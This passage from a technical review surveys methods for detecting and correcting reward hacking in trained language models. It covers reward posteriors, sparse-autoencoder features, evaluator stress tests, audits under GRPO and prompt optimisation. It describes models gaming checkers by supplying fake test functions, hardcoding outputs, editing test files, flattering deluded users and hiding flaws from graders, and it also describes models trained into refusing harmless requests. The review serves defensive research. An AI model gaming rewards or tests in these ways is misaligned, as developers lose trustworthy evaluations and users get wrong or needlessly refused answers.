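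$$e^{-701/2048} = 0.71$$

which is a reduction of 29%. Accuracy on pairs hardly changed (76.0% with one round and 75.2% with five). Splitting the data into rounds isn't responsible for the narrowing either, at least in theory. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in parts, so the difference must come from additional data or from the approximation.

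In a more convincing test, Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts as misleading cues and tried to identify the resulting answers. When they compared an answer whose prompt had a keyword with one whose prompt did not, the variance of the inferred reward was higher for the keyword answer 86 to 88% of the time. The mean inferred reward separated the two kinds of answers less well (63 to 70%), and the toxicity classifier did little better than chance (55 to 58%).

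Bou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and an answer's distance from the training data, as evidence that the uncertainty is meaningful. However, most of this correlation follows from the method. With standardised features and independent weights, the variance is

$$\sum_i \sigma_i^2\, \phi_i(o)^2$$

where φᵢ(o) is feature i of answer o and σᵢ² is the variance of its weight. This is already a weighted squared distance from the average training answer. It will be large for any unusual answer, whether or not the reward is wrong there.

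The last test was to train the original model on the mean inferred reward. With the posterior from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With posteriors from later rounds, its answers were fluent and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. This is good evidence that a poorly determined reward is dangerous to train on, but the width of a posterior doesn't show in advance whether it is narrow enough for safe training.

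### Finding the features behind hacking

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, also compare a model before and after RLHF, but they try to separate the legitimate parts of its objective from the exploits. They assume that RLHF makes an answer more likely in proportion to the exponential of its reward. If π₀ is the model before training and π_E the model after it, the reward is then

$$R(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \log Z(x)$$

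where Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. Suppose that a model gave long answers to some prompt 20% of the time before training and 60% after. Long answers then have a reward of log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 and short ones log(0.4/0.8) = −0.69, leaving out the constant. Training acted as if a long answer were worth 1.79 more. This doesn't show whether the length itself earned the reward or whether the long answers were also more accurate.

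To estimate R, Beigi and colleagues train a network to pick out one answer by the trained model from a set that also contains four answers by the original model. (With one original answer instead of four, this would be the Bradley-Terry loss.) They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The reward becomes a sum of separate contributions:

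$$R(x,y) \approx \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c$$

Here fᵢ is how active feature i is, ωᵢ is its effect on the reward, and c is a constant. A person can find out what a feature represents by looking at the answers that activate it most strongly.

Beigi and colleagues next take a set of known hacked answers and look for features that contribute more than usual to their reward. If a feature for padding normally contributes 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, but contributes 0.9 on the hacked answers, its contribution is four standard deviations above normal. They flag a feature if it raises the reward of hacked answers and its contribution is more than two standard deviations above normal.

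The reconstruction was tested on models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and original rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84 to 88% of pairs. Models trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46 to 49% of comparisons against the models trained on the original rewards, where 50% would mean equal quality.

The next experiment covered three kinds of hacking: overoptimising a synthetic reward, writing needlessly long answers and refusing harmless requests. The flagged features separated hacked answers from others with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91. (AUROC is the probability that a hacked answer scores higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance.) The proxy reward alone reached 0.68 to 0.72. A simple length rule reached 0.79 on needlessly long answers, but the rules for the other two kinds reached only 0.58 and 0.63.

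Beigi and colleagues then retrained the models on a reward that subtracted the contributions of the flagged features. In the model that had refused too much, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. Like PBRR, this approach keeps the useful part of a reward and changes the rest.

The main weakness is that someone must first supply about 100 to 500 hacked answers. The method can identify the features behind a known exploit and find more answers that use it, but an exploit that nobody has noticed won't be among the examples.

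### Stress-testing the evaluator

A developer can also test what an evaluator rewards by changing an answer in a way that shouldn't affect its score. For example, they could add headings and bold type without changing the content, then check whether the score rises. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) proposes detecting exploits with tests of this kind.

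Shihab and colleagues' paper, last revised in January 2026, is a new version of their study of six reward-hacking detectors. For stress tests in reinforcement learning, it reports the same precision (78.4%) and recall (81.7%) that they had earlier reported for the detectors. Two different methods are unlikely to produce identical results, so the figures are weak evidence for either method until someone explains the match.

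Stress tests are still useful because they can reveal an error that every member of an ensemble shares. If five reward models all give a higher score to the version with headings, the test reveals the problem even though the models agree. But someone has to think of the right change, and it must not affect the quality of the answer.

### When the reward is certain and wrong

Many language models are also trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for code, gives a reward of 1 to an answer that passes and 0 to one that fails. Suppose that two of eight programs solve the problem, two pass by exploiting the tests and four fail. The solutions and the exploits all get a reward of 1. Because the checker's reward is known, a posterior has no uncertainty about it to capture. With enough data, ten reward models trained to imitate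 the checker would all learn to give exploits a reward of 1, so making a policy cautious about uncertain rewards would not discourage exploits.

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record can't reveal accepted errors, and also that no method using only this record can guarantee fewer exploits without risking fewer correct answers. This is because a second task could have the same checker verdicts even if the two exploits were the correct programs and the two correct programs were exploits. Any method based on those verdicts would make the same update in both tasks, so an update that reduces exploits in one would reduce correct answers in the other.

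Training can also reinforce exploits, because it rewards any answer the model already produces that passes, including exploits. In a simple simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of exploits among accepted answers. When the share was 10%, training raised the rate of correct answers. At 30%, the rate rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

They then trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that ended correctly but was otherwise wrong. By the end of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

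### Auditing a sample of accepted answers

The remedy is to check some accepted answers with a stronger test. If p is the probability that the checker accepts an answer, p_G the probability of a correct answer and p_H that of an exploit, and the checker accepts every correct answer, then

$$p = p_G + p_H$$

Moya and colleagues push the model away from the exploits found in the audits, after first removing the part of this push that would change p. Any resulting drop in exploits then comes with an equal rise in correct answers.

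They also prove a bound on q, the share of accepted answers that are exploits, after training for a time t:

$$q(t) \le c + \big(q(0) - c\big)\,e^{-\lambda\kappa t}, \qquad c = \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}$$

Here λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effective the audits are, and D is a limit on how strongly ordinary training favours exploits. The bound moves exponentially from the initial share towards c, which stays above zero as long as training keeps favouring exploits. The proof requires the audits to cover every exploit the model might produce.

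In the digit experiment, much less coverage was enough. Auditing every accepted answer raised the rate of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%. However, the task had one obvious exploit, so a sample of exploits was representative.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, found that random audits can fail on harder tasks. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to solve programming problems from the website LeetCode. At the start of this training, 24% of the model's answers were exploits. One exploit was to supply a fake test function for the checker to run.

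The training algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each problem and compares their rewards. In a group of K answers of which k pass, a passing answer gets a push of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

if all the failing answers have the same reward. With 16 answers, the push is 3.75 for an exploit that is the only one to pass, but 0.56 if twelve answers pass. Li and colleagues therefore audit the groups with the fewest passes first, where an undetected exploit does the most damage.

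Li and colleagues also found that treating a detected exploit as a failure isn't enough. A pass on LeetCode received 3.5 points and an ordinary failure 0.5. If all the passing answers in a group are exploits and each now gets 0.5, every answer in the group has the same reward and the model learns nothing from it. They instead gave detected exploits −2.5, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above it, so training pushes the model away from the exploits as strongly as it would otherwise have pushed towards them.

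| Audit method, 33% of accepted answers | Exploits late in training |
|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | Near zero |
| Groups in random order | 36 to 52% |
| Individual answers at random | 46 to 56% |

All three methods used the same penalty and budget rule, with three training runs each. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes also took about half as many audits in total, because the number of accepted answers fell as the exploits disappeared.

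In a second task, a model had to reach a target number by arithmetic. The same method used 28% as many audits as checking every answer, and its accuracy on new problems stayed within about two points of that achieved with a full audit. Two methods that scaled up the corrections to compensate for unaudited answers also suppressed the exploits, but their accuracy was 6 to 12 points lower. Li and colleagues attribute much of this loss to the randomness of the corrections.

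No single level of audit coverage is therefore enough for every task. Auditing a random quarter worked for the digits, but auditing a random third failed on LeetCode. Which answers the developer audits, and how training uses the results, can matter more than the number of audits.

Both studies also assume that the stronger check is right. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of detecting exploits in programming tasks where a model could hardcode the expected outputs or edit the test files. A language model judge was highly effective at catching clear cases, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. This suggests that reading the code can be a better audit than running more tests, although ambiguous cases remain difficult.

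### Making exploits readable

Audits examine answers one at a time. Another approach is to improve the model's instructions instead of its weights, which makes its strategy readable. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) uses an existing method called GEPA, in which one language model does the task and another rewrites its instructions. The second model sees a batch of answers with their rewards and proposes new instructions. GEPA keeps them if the average reward rises, and repeats until the budget runs out. If an exploit earns a high reward, the final instructions may describe it in plain language.

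They tested this on three tasks with flawed rewards:

- **Hinted questions.** Half of a set of multiple-choice questions contain a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward is for giving that answer.
- **Flattery.** The reward is for agreeing with a deluded user if the user's past conversations suggest trust in AI, but for a sensible reply otherwise.
- **Word chains.** The model has to link words and criticise its own links, but the grader also reads the criticism. Leaving out the flaws can therefore raise the score.

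For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained models on the same rewards by reinforcement learning and examined the reasoning those models wrote before answering. Among models that exploited the reward often, the optimised instructions described the exploit more consistently than the written reasoning. A language model judged whether each text described the exploit, and separate judges decided whether an answer used it. The judges agreed with human annotators on 88% of labels, and the annotators agreed with each other on 93%.

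Readable instructions are also easy to repair. When another language model deleted the parts that described the exploit, the true reward rose and exploitation fell, without retraining. That model had been told which exploit to remove, so the result doesn't show that it would have recognised the problem by itself.

The tasks favour the method because Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning. They also told the optimiser to look for exploits in most runs, although the method's advantage seemed to remain without this instruction. When a model exploited the reward only occasionally, its instructions and its reasoning both described the exploit less often.

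Reinforcement learning needed about 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model as GEPA, so a developer could use GEPA to look for flaws in a reward before the main training. GEPA could also supply the hacked answers that Beigi and colleagues' method requires. But reinforcement learning may find exploits that are hard to put into words, and these could exist even if GEPA's instructions show no sign of reward hacking.

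### Guarantees and scores

Most of these methods produce a score that helps people decide what to inspect. Few put an upper bound on the probability of error, and those that do rely on strong assumptions.

| Method | What it produces | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model ensemble | Disagreement between scores | None |
| Posterior over a model's objective | A range of possible rewards | Probabilities that depend on the model and the approximation |
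| Features behind known hacks | Suspect features and a score for each answer | Limit on false alarms among features, none for answers |
| Caution | A lowered score | Theorem for a simplified linear case |
| Stress test | A flag | None |
| Audits during training | A corrected model | Bound on exploits if the audits cover all of them |
| Random audit of a fixed model | An estimated share of exploits | Confidence bound if the stronger check is right |
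| Prompt optimisation | Readable instructions | None |

Yu and colleagues call their lowered score a lower confidence bound, but they don't state the probability that it is below the true reward. Their theorem shows that the cautious method's average advantage over ordinary best-of-N sampling grows at least in proportion to √(log N) when rewards are linear and other suitable conditions hold.

Beigi and colleagues test each feature by drawing 1,000 random sets of ordinary answers and counting how often the feature scores as high on a random set as on the hacked answers. They then apply a standard correction that is supposed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features below 5%. However, if no random set scores as high, the feature gets a p-value of exactly zero, although 1,000 sets can only show that the p-value is probably below a few thousandths. With more than 2,000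 features to test, a single feature would need a p-value of about 0.00002 to pass on its own. Even a valid test would show only that a feature is unusually active in hacked answers, not that it causes the hacking.

The random audit in the table is the simplest way to get a real confidence bound. Suppose that a developer stops training, draws 300 accepted answers at random and finds no exploits among them with a reliable stronger check. If at least 1% of accepted answers were exploits, the probability of this result would be at most

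$$0.99^{300} = 0.049$$

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the share is below 1%. This bound requires no prior and no model of how people rank answers, but it applies only to that version of the model and to similar prompts. Ruling out exploits that occur once in 10,000 answers would take about 30,000 audits.

The sample must also be random. Li and colleagues' audits concentrate on groups with few passes, so the share of exploits in those audits isn't an estimate of the share among all accepted answers. A developer who uses their method during training should set aside some audits for a random sample at the end.
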